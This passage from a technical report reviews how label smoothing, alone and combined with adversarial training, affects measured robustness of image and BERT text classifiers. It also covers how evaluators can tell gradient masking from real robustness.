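| PGD | 20 | ε/10 | None | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD | 40 | ε/20 | None | 73.15% | 51.14% |
| PGD, margin loss | 20 | ε/10 | None | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| MultiTargeted | 20 | ε/10 | 18 | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | Adaptive | 1 | 6.86% | 49.35% |
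| Output Diversified Initialization | 20 | ε/10 | 20 | 0.15% | 49.13% |

MultiTargeted aims at a different wrong class after each restart. Output Diversified Initialization chooses starting points that give the network diverse logits, then runs PGD from each. (Fu and colleagues label the Auto-PGD column "AA", for AutoAttack, but it is only one of AutoAttack's four components.)

PGD became weaker when Fu and colleagues replaced ten steps with 20 smaller ones, but Summers and Dinneen found that more steps made the attack stronger. The results are compatible because Summers and Dinneen kept the step size at 0.0078, so the steps in their 1,000-step attack could add up to 260ε in each colour value. Fu and colleagues halved the step size whenever they doubled the number of steps, so the steps in each of their PGD attacks could add up to only 2ε.

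A distance of 2ε is just enough to cross the permitted range once. If the first half of the steps move a colour value in the wrong direction, the second half can only bring it back to where it started. Larger steps or a longer path let an attack recover from a bad start. Recovering matters little for the adversarially trained network, whose accuracy hardly changed between 10 and 40 steps.

Fu and colleagues attribute the success of the newer attacks mainly to restarts. Restarts help, but Auto-PGD used only one and still reduced accuracy to 6.86%. It took 100 steps, with an initial step size of 2ε, so its longer path may have been enough. Changing only the loss, from cross-entropy to margin loss, had almost no effect. Comparing MultiTargeted with Output Diversified Initialization tells us more about starting points. Both used 20 small steps and about 20 restarts, but accuracy was 25.02% under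 MultiTargeted and 0.15% under Output Diversified Initialization. The starting point also mattered in the Carlini–Wagner test, where the attack was much stronger when it started from a black image than from the original photograph.

An accuracy of 0.15% means that the network classified only 15 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images correctly under attack, which rules out any useful robustness for this network at ε = 8/255. Ma and colleagues later reduced the accuracy of a network with lighter smoothing to 0.00% at the same limit, so the failure was not specific to α = 0.9. Neither result rules out a small gain at a lower limit, because two networks can both have close to zero accuracy at 8/255 even if it takes changes of 2/255 to fool one and only 1/255 to fool the other.

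Fu and colleagues also report 99.03% accuracy under FGSM for a smoothed MNIST network and 34.23% under PGD for a smoothed CIFAR-100 network. Without smoothing, accuracy was 0% and 0.03%. They did not run the stronger attacks on these two networks. The CIFAR-100 result contrasts with the 0.2% that Summers and Dinneen found under 20-step PGD. The two studies differed in architecture, training and attack details, and such differences can evidently change measured accuracy from almost zero to a level that suggests some robustness, even without a better attack.

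### Attacks transferred to a smoothed network

Fu and colleagues also crafted adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tried them on the smoothed and adversarially trained ones.

| Attack on the ordinary network | Accuracy, label smoothing | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50.31% | 84.75% |
| PGD | 8.15% | 85.15% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 9.23% | 85.19% |

The smoothed network kept 74.83% accuracy under a white-box attack that ran 20 steps of PGD on its own gradients. PGD examples made on the ordinary network fooled it far more often. If both attacks were tested on the same images, at least two-thirds of those images had adversarial examples that the white-box attack missed.

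Fu and colleagues may have calculated these percentages on only some of the test images, such as those that the ordinary network classified correctly. A second adversarially trained network in the same test had 88.63% accuracy on the transferred PGD examples but only 84.92% on clean images, and an attack should not improve accuracy.

Summers and Dinneen obtained a very different result with ten-step PGD. Their smoothed network kept 66.7% accuracy on adversarial examples generated on an ordinary network. In the following table, the columns show the network used to generate the examples, and the rows show the network tested on them.

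| Data | Target | Ordinary source | Smoothed source | Adversarially trained source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 26.8% | 32.0% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed | 66.7% | 67.3% | 75.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained | 69.8% | 69.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 33.3% | 31.7% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Smoothed | 37.0% | 31.6% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarially trained | 37.6% | 34.0% | 33.4% |

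The transferred examples from Summers and Dinneen seem to have been fairly weak, because they left even a second ordinary network with 26.8% accuracy. Fu and colleagues give no such baseline, so the 8.15% and 66.7% are hard to compare. The networks also differed in size and probably in smoothing strength.

On CIFAR-10, smoothing still raised accuracy on the same transferred examples from 26.8% to 66.7%. Smoothing must have changed the decision boundary in the directions that fool ordinary networks, because the attack never used the smoothed network's gradients and so masking them could not have caused the gain. But white-box PGD with 1,000 steps had reduced this kind of network's accuracy to 7.2%, so perturbations of the allowed size could still cross the boundary in other directions.

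Summers and Dinneen consider label smoothing a useful defence against attackers who can't see the network. On CIFAR-10, the lowest accuracy of smoothed networks across all the source networks they tried was 66.7%, more than ten points above the lowest for any other method. When they crafted examples on a smoothed network with 1,000 steps instead of ten, accuracy fell only from 67.3% to 60.8%. But on CIFAR-100, smoothing improved accuracy by just 3.7 points on examples crafted on an ordinary network.

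Fu and colleagues likewise recommend smoothing where a low level of defence is needed quickly, because it takes almost no extra work. Their transfer results weaken this advice, because an attacker who trains an ordinary network on similar data can defeat the defence without access to the smoothed network.

### Attacks made on a smoothed network

Smoothing also affects how useful a network is to an attacker as a substitute. Let g_F be the substitute's loss gradient at an image and g_G the target's. If the attacker moves the image a short distance ε along g_F, the target's loss rises by approximately:

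ε‖g_G‖₂ · S, where S = (g_F · g_G)/(‖g_F‖₂‖g_G‖₂)

S is the cosine similarity between the substitute's gradient, g_F, and the target's gradient. With S = 0.5, the transferred step is half as effective as a step of the same length along the target's own gradient. The size of g_F cancels out, so smaller gradients in the substitute make no difference by themselves.

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* measures both the similarity between networks' gradients and the smoothness of each network. It defines smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image, averaged over images. When this eigenvalue is small, the gradient changes slowly, so an attack's direction stays useful for longer. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, label smoothing made networks smoother but made their gradients less similar to those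 of other networks. The loss of similarity outweighed the gain in smoothness, so attacks transferred from label-smoothed substitutes were weaker.

Smoothing can increase this curvature at very confident images and still lower the average, as it can with the size of the loss gradient. Curvature is therefore a limited guide to robustness. Lee and colleagues start from the observation that robust networks have loss surfaces with small curvature, but smoothed networks can have lower average curvature and still be easy to fool.

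Summers and Dinneen's results only partly agree with the finding about substitutes. On CIFAR-10, smoothing the source weakened the attack, leaving an ordinary network with 32.0% accuracy instead of 26.8%. But on CIFAR-100, the smoothed source was more effective against all three kinds of target in the table, by 1.6 to 5.4 points. It is therefore worth trying both smoothed and unsmoothed sources when testing a defence with transferred examples.

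*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* finds the same loss of transferability with mixup and two other ways of altering the training data. It also suggests that the default training of vision transformers may be why attacks generated with them transfer poorly. Earlier work attributed the poor transfer to attacks that were too weak to exploit these networks fully.

### Attacks that swap words

Attacks on text classifiers replace words, ideally with others of similar meaning, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether smoothing helps against these attacks, using BERT, a language model, trained further on each classification task. The main experiments used α = 0.45, which gives the correct class a target of 0.775 when there are two classes.

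They used two black-box attacks and two white-box ones:

- **TextFooler** ranks the words by their importance to the prediction and replaces the important ones with synonyms.
- **BAE** asks another language model for replacements.
- **SemAttack** looks for changes to the numerical representations of words, using an objective like that of the Carlini–Wagner attack.
- **The gradient-based attack** uses gradients to learn which replacements are likely to work, then samples texts accordingly.

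The table shows the share of correctly classified texts that each attack caused the model to misclassify, so lower numbers mean a more robust model. Each cell gives the result without label smoothing first, then with it.

| Task | TextFooler | BAE | SemAttack | Gradient-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 96.38% → 88.92% | 57.11% → 53.42% | 86.41% → 54.05% | 98.38% → 82.94% |
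| News topics (AG News) | 88.26% → 77.47% | 74.83% → 62.82% | 52.65% → 30.49% | 98.63% → 68.88% |
| Restaurant reviews (Yelp) | 99.32% → 92.90% | 55.35% → 45.14% | 93.55% → 36.17% | 99.90% → 87.02% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 96.50% → 96.15% | 74.95% → 74.82% | 99.11% → 91.94% | 96.10% → 86.36% |

Yang and colleagues present it as a strength that smoothing helped more against the white-box attacks, but this can equally be a symptom of masked gradients. On Yelp, for example, smoothing raised robust accuracy (clean accuracy multiplied by the share of texts that survived the attack) from 6.3% to 62.4% under SemAttack, but only from 0.7% to 6.9% under TextFooler, which needs no gradients. The comparison is not strict, because the two attacks don't allow exactly the same replacements. Still, most of the texts that survived SemAttack were evidently not safe from synonym replacement in general.

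Like the Carlini–Wagner attack, SemAttack may have been sensitive to the size of the logits. If the weight on its logit term was the same for both networks, smoothing could have weakened the attack without making the classifier more robust. Yang and colleagues don't test this.

Misleading input gradients can't explain the gains against TextFooler and BAE, whose success on AG News fell by 11 to 12 percentage points with smoothing. The attacks also had to alter the texts somewhat more. On SST-2, the average similarity between TextFooler's successful examples and the original texts fell from 0.800 to 0.779. These results suggest a modest real improvement in robustness, but both attacks search only a small part of the possible replacements, and a better search might eliminate the improvement.

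Smoothing didn't help in every case. On SNLI, the black-box results changed by a few tenths of a point, too little to interpret with 1,000 test examples. For ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, smoothing reduced TextFooler's success rate on AG News from 77.66% to 56.72% but raised BAE's on SST-2 from 60.15% to 65.02%. Gains were generally smaller when the classifier was trained on one dataset and tested on another. For instance, smoothing reduced TextFooler's success rate from 99.57% to 98.27% against a BERT classifier trained on film reviews and tested on restaurant reviews.

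Yang and colleagues count lower confidence on successful adversarial texts as a second benefit. On SST-2, the average confidence in TextFooler's successful examples fell from 78.43% to 63.62%. But smoothing also lowers confidence in correct predictions, because the training target is only 0.775, so this drop alone doesn't show that the classifier has become better at telling attacked texts from ordinary ones.

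Text attacks may also alter the meaning of the input when they replace words, a problem that small changes to pixels mostly avoid. In one of the paper's examples, BAE changes "half-baked and overheated" in a film review to "warm and overheated". A classifier that changes its prediction after this edit may be responding to a real difference in meaning.

### Certificates and exhaustive search

Proving robustness requires a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input within a stated limit alters the prediction. The share of test images with this guarantee is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

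One way to certify an image is to bound how fast its logit gaps can fall. Let L_j be the largest ℓ1 norm that the gradient of the gap z_y − z_j reaches anywhere within the attacker's region. An attack with an ℓ∞ limit of ε can then lower the gap by at most εL_j, so the prediction is safe if, for every wrong class j:

z_y − z_j > εL_j

This resembles the linear estimate of the distance to an error, but it uses the steepest gradient in the whole region instead of the gradient at the image, so a plateau can't inflate it. In the earlier example with the gap m · tanh(kx), the linear estimate at kx = 3 was 33.6 times the true distance. The steepest slope is mk, at the boundary, so the certified distance is tanh(3)/k, about a third of the true one. This is too cautious, but the certified distance never exceeds the true distance.

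None of the attack studies above provides a certificate for a label-smoothed network. Mosbach and colleagues explain that certificates were rare in 2018 because the guaranteed bounds were usually too low to be useful unless training also maximised them, and that extra training could interfere with the defence being tested. The methods also didn't scale to datasets the size of ImageNet. For the CIFAR-10 network that kept 0.15% accuracy, a certificate would add almost nothing, since the true robust accuracy must lie between 0% and 0.15%. A certificate would be more useful for the MNIST networks trained with smoothing and noise, where the gap between the published accuracy and zero is wide.

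It is impossible to check every permitted version of a photograph. With a limit of 8/255, each colour value can take up to 17 levels, which gives a CIFAR-10 image as many as 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions. But a ten-word sentence with five allowed substitutes for each word has only about 60 million, and a computer can check them all. Yang and colleagues used attacks that search only some of the versions, so part of the robustness they measured could come from adversarial texts that the attacks missed.

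## What changes when label smoothing is combined with adversarial training?

In adversarial training, a network learns from attacked images instead of the originals. If the labels are also smoothed, the loss is lowest at a particular logit gap on the attacked image, so smoothing constrains the logits some distance away from the data. Moderate smoothing raises robust accuracy under AutoAttack by up to about 0.8 percentage points. Heavy smoothing has produced much larger gains under PGD, but most of them came from masked gradients. Calculations without a named source are original to this report.

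### The target at the worst nearby image

Adversarial training consists of two nested problems:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y) ]

The inner problem, which the attacker solves, is to find the change δ within the limit ε that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to adjust the weights θ to lower the loss on the resulting image. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with a few PGD steps, or a single FGSM step to save time.

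Adversarial training can use different labels for finding the perturbation δ and for updating the weights. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) searches for δ with the one-hot label and smooths the label only when updating the weights. An attack on the smoothed loss can push an image further toward its correct class once its logit gaps exceed M*, and searching with the one-hot label avoids this.

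Suppose the inner attack always finds the image within ε of the original where the correct class has the lowest probability, and the network fits the softened target there exactly. With ten classes and α = 0.1, that probability is 0.91. The correct class then has a probability of at least 0.91 everywhere within ε, so no adversarial example exists there. Smoothing on ordinary images gives no such guarantee, because it sets the probabilities only at the original image. But if the inner attack misses the worst image, the network learns the softened target at a fairly harmless one, and errors elsewhere within ε go uncorrected.

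### Less overfitting or a weaker training attack

Adversarially trained networks often become less robust on test images late in training, while still improving on the training images. Researchers call this robust overfitting, and one-hot labels may contribute to it. An attack changes the image, but the one-hot label still gives one class full probability. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) describes such labels as noisy for this reason, and Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Soften to Defend*, link robust overfitting to the memorisation of noisy labels. A softened label reduces the pressure to memorise, because the loss no longer keeps falling as the gap between the correct class's logit and the others grows. But according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), there is still no unified explanation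 of why soft labels both raise peak robustness and reduce overfitting.

A second explanation is that soft labels make the loss smoother. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) tested label smoothing in networks trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, and found some improvement with all four training strategies it compared. Randomly changing some labels helped less, which the paper attributes to label noise not making the loss smoother. This can't be the whole reason, because cross-entropy is linear in the target, so if training redraws the random labels each time, their average loss is exactly the label-smoothing loss. The difference must come from the randomness of individual updates, or from the network memorising wrong labels that stay fixed.

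The opposing effect is that the training attack can get weaker. This attack follows the network's gradients, so if they become misleading, the training loss falls even though the errors remain. This can happen without any smoothing. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network on plain FGSM examples with one-hot labels. Its accuracy was 55.2% on clean images, 99.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under seven-step PGD. They attribute this to label leaking, in which the network infers the correct class from the pattern that the attack adds. Starting each FGSM step from a random point within the perturbation limit raised accuracy under seven-step PGD to 46.4%.

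### Training designed to mask gradients

In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) built a training method called Mask-AT to show how smoothing can produce false robustness. Mask-AT adds uniform noise of up to ηε to every colour value, takes one FGSM step, brings the result back within ε of the original image and trains on it with a softened label.

An 18-layer residual network was adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with one attack step and ε = 8/255. Without smoothing, a larger η raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD, to zero at η = 6. Raising the smoothing strength to s = 0.75 then lifted accuracy under the same attack to about 75%, and clean accuracy stayed high. Most of the gradient masking disappeared when training used ten attack steps instead of one.

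The size of the random start helps explain this result. With η = 6, the noise moves a colour value by up to 48/255. If the FGSM step has the usual length ε, any value that starts more than 2ε from the original ends up at the limit on the same side, whatever the sign of the gradient. On average, two-thirds of the colour values start that far away. Mask-AT at η = 6 is therefore closer to training on random noise than on attacked images. As in the earlier MNIST experiments, noise can flatten the logits when smoothing keeps the softmax unsaturated.

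Softened labels can make the derivatives of the training loss with respect to the logits larger. If the correct class has a probability of 0.99 and s = 0.75, its derivative is −0.01 with the one-hot label and +0.74 with the softened one. Naseer and colleagues argue instead that softened labels always make these derivatives smaller, but their experiments don't depend on this argument.

To expose the hidden errors, they designed an attack that takes guidance from a surrogate, a second network trained by a method that doesn't mask gradients. In an ordinary transferred attack, the surrogate alone determines the adversarial example. Here, each PGD step maximises a loss that depends on both networks and has two parts:

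- **Direction:** this part makes the target network's logits less similar to those for the original image and more similar to the surrogate's logits for the attacked image.
- **Rescaling:** this part is a cross-entropy loss computed after multiplying the two networks' logits class by class and dividing by the norm of the target's logits.

The gradient passes through both the surrogate and the target, so the surrogate can still provide a direction where the target's logits are flat. The table shows results for WideResNets at ε = 8/255. FeaScatter and AvMix are defences that use heavy label smoothing, and AvMix also blends clean and attacked images.

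| Data | Training | s | PGD, 100 steps | Margin loss, 100 steps | Guided attack, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-step PGD | 0.5 | 46.8% | 45.8% | 44.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | FeaScatter | 0.5 | 68.6% | 60.6% | 40.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | AvMix | 0.5–0.7 | 70.4% | 59.7% | 46.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mask-AT | 0.75 | 72.9% | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Multi-step PGD | 0.5 | 25.6% | 23.6% | 23.4% |
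| CIFAR-100 | FeaScatter | 0.5 | 42.0% | 24.6% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | AvMix | 0.5–0.7 | 43.2% | 27.4% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mask-AT | 0.75 | 39.5% | 25.2% | 1.6% |

Multi-step training with smoothing lost only about two points under the guided attack, while Mask-AT lost more than half its apparent robustness on CIFAR-10 and nearly all of it on CIFAR-100. Even 29.7% is probably an overestimate, because accuracy was still falling as the attack got longer. FeaScatter and AvMix differ from multi-step training in more than their labels, so the table alone doesn't show that smoothing caused their masking. The Mask-AT experiment is better evidence because only the smoothing strength changed in it.

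A surrogate isn't always necessary for the attack to work. On CIFAR-100, Auto-PGD with the ratio loss reduced FeaScatter's accuracy to 3.0% without one, and adding guidance from a surrogate lowered it to 0.71%.

### Perturbing the label as well as the image

Wang and Zhang treat the label as something else the attacker can change:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{x′, y′} L(x′, y′) ]

The image x′ stays within ε of x, and y′ is a probability distribution whose entries differ from the one-hot label by at most ε_y. For small changes, they derive the approximate bound:

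L(x′, y′) ≤ L(x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ + ε_y‖∇_yL‖₁

Minimising the bound favours small gradients with respect to both the image and the label. The derivative of the loss with respect to the label's entry for class k is −ln p_k. Summing over the classes gives:

‖∇_yL‖₁ = −K ln p_y + Σ_{j≠y} M_j

The second term is the sum of the logit gaps, so the label part of the bound contains the same penalty as label smoothing.

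In practice, the method attacks the image with one step from a random start, aimed at the most probable wrong class. A formula then sets the label, giving less probable wrong classes larger targets and the correct class β times the largest of those targets. If all wrong classes are equally probable, the result is ordinary smoothing, with s = 0.5 for ten classes and β = 9. For the earlier cat photograph, where "dog" is the class an attacker would most easily reach, the formula gives 0.529 to "cat", only 0.0002 to "dog" and 0.059 to each of the other eight classes.

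On CIFAR-10, the one-step method with one-hot labels had 43.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Uniform smoothing raised this to 53.3%, and the perturbed labels to 55.3%. The best version, trained longer and with perturbations limited to 4/255, kept 59.3% accuracy under a 1,000-step attack with the margin loss and a limit of 8/255. The paper's own network with standard adversarial training had 48.1% under a 200-step attack.

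Under the 200-step margin attack at 8/255, bilateral training with a limit of 4/255 gave 60.3% accuracy, while training at 8/255 gave 53.6%. This cast doubt on the reported robustness, since the network oddly resisted large changes better after training on smaller ones. Wang and Zhang ruled out gradient masking because transferred attacks were weaker than white-box ones, but that comparison can't rule it out if both attacks are weak. Ma and colleagues found that bilateral training fell well below standard adversarial training under AutoAttack.

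Wang and Zhang sought small gradients because the squared ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient averaged 395 in an ordinary network and only 3.8 in an adversarially trained one. But the smallest gradient came from the ordinary network, as in the ImageNet measurements by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues.

### Gains that survive stronger attacks

The clearest evidence of a real benefit comes from Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, who added smoothing to multi-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They tested an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) and a WideResNet-34-10. (For ten classes, the two smoothing conventions differ by only a tenth, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

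| Smoothing strength | ResNet-18, PGD, 10 steps | ResNet-18, margin loss, 1,000 steps | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet, PGD, 10 steps | WideResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.58% | 50.55% | 48.51% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| 0.1 | 54.04% | 50.59% | 48.76% | 56.88% | 52.74% |
| 0.2 | 54.22% | 50.90% | 49.20% | 57.31% | 53.00% |
| 0.3 | 54.34% | 50.85% | 49.24% | 57.55% | 52.70% |
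| 0.4 | 54.13% | 50.44% | 48.83% | 57.63% | 52.71% |

Clean accuracy stayed within about 0.2 points of its original value. The largest gain under AutoAttack was 0.73 points for the smaller network and 0.81 for the larger one. On the larger network, accuracy under ten-step PGD was still rising at a smoothing strength of 0.4, but accuracy under AutoAttack had peaked at 0.2, so someone who tuned the smoothing with PGD alone would choose too much.

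Pang and colleagues put the benefit at 0.5 to 1 percentage points under strong attacks and suggest that it comes from better-calibrated confidence. The margin-loss column shows a smaller gain, at most 0.35 points, and a slight drop at 0.4. These differences are small but may not be due to chance alone. In five runs of TRADES, a related method that penalises differences between a network's outputs for clean and attacked images, accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of only 0.10 points.

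Other training settings mattered more than label smoothing. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each update, and raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased the WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.72% to 52.19%, over four times the best gain from smoothing. The same change, without smoothing, put TRADES first among methods without extra data on AutoAttack's public benchmark in 2020. When Pang and colleagues used a still larger network with a smooth activation function, smoothing with a strength of 0.1 added only 0.02 points.

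Their results may understate the effect of soft labels on robust overfitting, because they evaluated each network at the point in training where its accuracy under PGD was highest. Stopping there already avoids much of the later decline in robust accuracy, so a network trained to the end might benefit more from soft labels.

Mild smoothing also helped a little with faster training methods. For FastAT, which uses a single attack step from a random start, smoothing at a strength of 0.1 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.06% to 44.50%. So one-step training with smoothing doesn't necessarily mask gradients. Mask-AT combined one-step training with much heavier smoothing and a far larger random start.

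Heavy smoothing seems to matter little when the training attack takes several steps. Naseer and colleagues tested networks without smoothing (s = 0) and with it (s = 0.5) under their guided attack. Each cell gives the two accuracies in that order.

| Data | Multi-step PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.0% → 44.7% | 52.8% → 51.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.0% → 23.4% | 25.1% → 25.4% |
| SVHN | 46.0% → 46.3% | 55.0% → 55.9% |

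They cite the drop for TRADES on CIFAR-10 as evidence that heavy smoothing can reduce robustness. The other five comparisons show gains of 0.3 to 0.9 points, so the evidence for harm is weak. Ma and colleagues' network, adversarially trained with a smoothing parameter of 0.5, likewise showed almost no change under their strongest attack.

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* added training images labeled by another classifier, which was sometimes wrong. Smoothing only these labels reduced robust accuracy, although it might have been expected to help. The reduction had no clear relation to the smoothing strength.

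Pang and colleagues recommend a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 for CIFAR-10, together with careful testing for masked gradients.

### Different labels for different images

Uniform smoothing treats every training image alike, although some are much closer to another class than others. Customized adversarial training, from *CAT* (2020), gives each image its own perturbation limit ε_i and smooths its label in proportion:

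α_i = c · ε_i

Suppose that a cat photograph and a dog photograph are 32/255 apart in ℓ∞ distance, and that the training attack moves each straight towards the other. If it can move each image by at most 4/255, the attacked images are still 24/255 apart, and the "cat"–"dog" logit gap must fall from M* to −M* over that distance. If the limit doubles to 8/255, only 16/255 remains, so the average slope must be 1.5 times as steep for the same M*. If α also doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2, M* falls from 4.51 to 3.71 and the slope needs to be only 1.23 times as steep. The stronger smoothing therefore allows a gentler slope, and the boundary can stay where it was, but the lowest possible training loss rises from 0.500 to 0.867.

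Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, smooth each image's label in proportion to the image's difficulty. They argue that adversarial training makes hard examples disproportionately harder, so that a network can fit them only by memorising their labels. Removing these examples can improve robustness, but it's difficult to know how many to remove. They report that keeping them with smoothed labels improves robustness while still letting the network learn from them.

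The two rules can conflict. An image that tolerates large changes is usually an easy one, so customized training would smooth its label heavily, while difficulty-proportional smoothing would barely change it. If memorised labels are the main cause of robust overfitting, there is a more direct reason to use difficulty-proportional smoothing, because it weakens the labels that the network would otherwise have to memorise.

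Soft labels can also carry information about which classes an image resembles. In low-temperature distillation, which Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*, proposed, a teacher network trained on ordinary images supplies the labels. With the teacher's probabilities as p_teacher, the student's loss is:

L = L_CE(x, p_teacher) + λ · D(x′, x)

The first term trains the student to match the soft label on the clean image x. The second term penalises the difference between the student's outputs for x and the attacked image x′, as in TRADES. The training attack still uses the original label.

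The teacher's temperature determines how much class information the labels retain. If the cat photograph's logits came from the teacher, "dog" would get 0.114 at a temperature of 1 and each unrelated class 0.006. At a temperature of 5, the values would be 0.145 and 0.080, so the label would contain much less information about the cat's resemblance to a dog. Chen and Lee therefore keep the temperature low. They also keep the student's temperature fixed, whereas defensive distillation lowers it after training, which saturates the softmax.

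Low-temperature distillation had a reported robust accuracy of 55.09% on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, in a comparison with methods from RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues' retrained TRADES reached 53.94% with the same architecture. The difference of about 1.2 points is larger than the best gain from uniform smoothing, but the two studies didn't match their other training settings, and changing weight decay alone had moved accuracy by more than 1.2 points. Also perturbing the network's weights during training raised the distillation result to 58.19%. On ImageNet, low-temperature distillation reached 42.08%, about four points better than earlier results with the same architecture.

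## How can an evaluator tell small gradients from real robustness?

A small input gradient can mean that the nearest misclassified inputs are far from the image, or only that the logits are flat around it. To find out which, an evaluator has to search for misclassified inputs with attacks that still work where the logits are flat. Finding one within the perturbation limit ε proves that the model isn't robust at that image, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is. Calculations without a named source are original.

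### Five warning signs

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack finds more errors than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack finds more errors than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within ε, with 100,000 points or more, finds errors where a gradient-based attack doesn't.
- A larger ε does not lead to more errors.

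In each case, an attack with more information or a larger search space does no better than one with less, so it must be missing inputs that the model misclassifies. Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs may not cover every case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) expands them into a long checklist, but calls its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". The Adv-Interp defence passed the usual tests of this kind, yet its accuracy under AutoAttack was half its accuracy under PGD.

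Faulty attack code can also make a network look robust. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) attributes unreliable evaluations to mismatched models, unverified implementations and unequal computing budgets. Its benchmark, AttackBench, ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks by how close they come to the best result. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes robustness tests as particularly sensitive to attack settings and implementation details. A simple precaution is to run the same code on an ordinary network, whose accuracy at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 should fall to about zero.

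### Steps, restarts and a larger ε

Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that doubling the number of steps doesn't help the attack. The step size must stay fixed for this test. If it halves whenever the number of steps doubles, as in the PGD tests by Fu and colleagues, the attack can't travel any further than before. Mosbach and colleagues advise a grid search over the number of steps and the step size.

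Restarts reveal errors that only some starting points lead to. If n random starts have all failed on an image, the chance of success per start could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 failures, this upper limit is 3%, so 1,000 more starts could easily find an error. Restarts help much less when the loss leads nearly every start in the same poor direction, as happened with Adv-Interp.

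Comparing FGSM with PGD is a quicker check. If PGD finds fewer errors than FGSM, it has become stuck or its steps have cancelled out. But PGD can find more errors than FGSM and still miss most of them, because both attacks rely on the same gradients.

Evaluators can test an attack at a larger ε, where they know how far accuracy should fall. At ε = 128/255, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same uniform grey. The network assigns that grey image to a single class, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy under the best attack is at most 10%. At ε = 1, the attacker can replace the photograph with any other image, so accuracy under the best attack must be zero unless the network always predicts the same class. An attack can pass this test and still miss adversarial examples at ε = 8/255, because it may need a much larger perturbation than the smallest one that would work.

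Accuracy under the best attack also can't rise with ε, because a larger ε allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that Auto-PGD's results did not change steadily with ε on one network trained on voting data, and that other networks had gradients of exactly zero. The paper traces these problems to floating-point rounding in extremely confident models and overcomes them with a modified ratio loss.

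### Searching without the network's gradients

Black-box attacks can expose weaknesses that a white-box attack misses, as they did with thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each colour value into a list of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, the defence kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% on examples transferred from another network. Athalye and colleagues then reduced its accuracy to 30% with a better white-box attack.

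*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) uses a similar comparison, training a network ten times with each group of settings. It treats much higher accuracy under ten-step PGD than under Square Attack as a sign of possible masking. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, because a white-box attack can be stronger on average and still miss errors that a black-box attack finds.

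SPSA doesn't use the model's gradients, but it still needs the loss to change when the image does, so a plateau or local peak in the loss can stop it. This probably happened with logit squeezing. The Boundary Attack, which is also gradient-free, uses only the predicted class and moves along the decision boundary, so flat logits and rounded probabilities don't affect it, but it needs many more queries.

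Transferred attacks are computed on a substitute network, so they don't use the target's gradients, but they can fail because the two networks make different errors. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore recommends a substitute as similar as possible to the target, and examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence. *Fluently Lying* (2026) treats a failed transfer as evidence against gradient masking. Its white-box attacks had a strong effect on an object detector, while transferred ones had almost none. The strong effect shows that the white-box attack did not fail completely, but a stronger one might still find more errors, and the paper leaves the full AutoAttack suite to future work.

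Random noise is the weakest of these searches. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a billion trials.

### Checking where the gradient leads

Attacking each wrong class in turn helps when the ordinary loss steers the attack toward a class that is hard to reach. With ten classes this takes nine runs per image, so the fair comparison is an untargeted attack with nine restarts. Targeted attacks can still fail if the correct logit dominates the gradient for every target.

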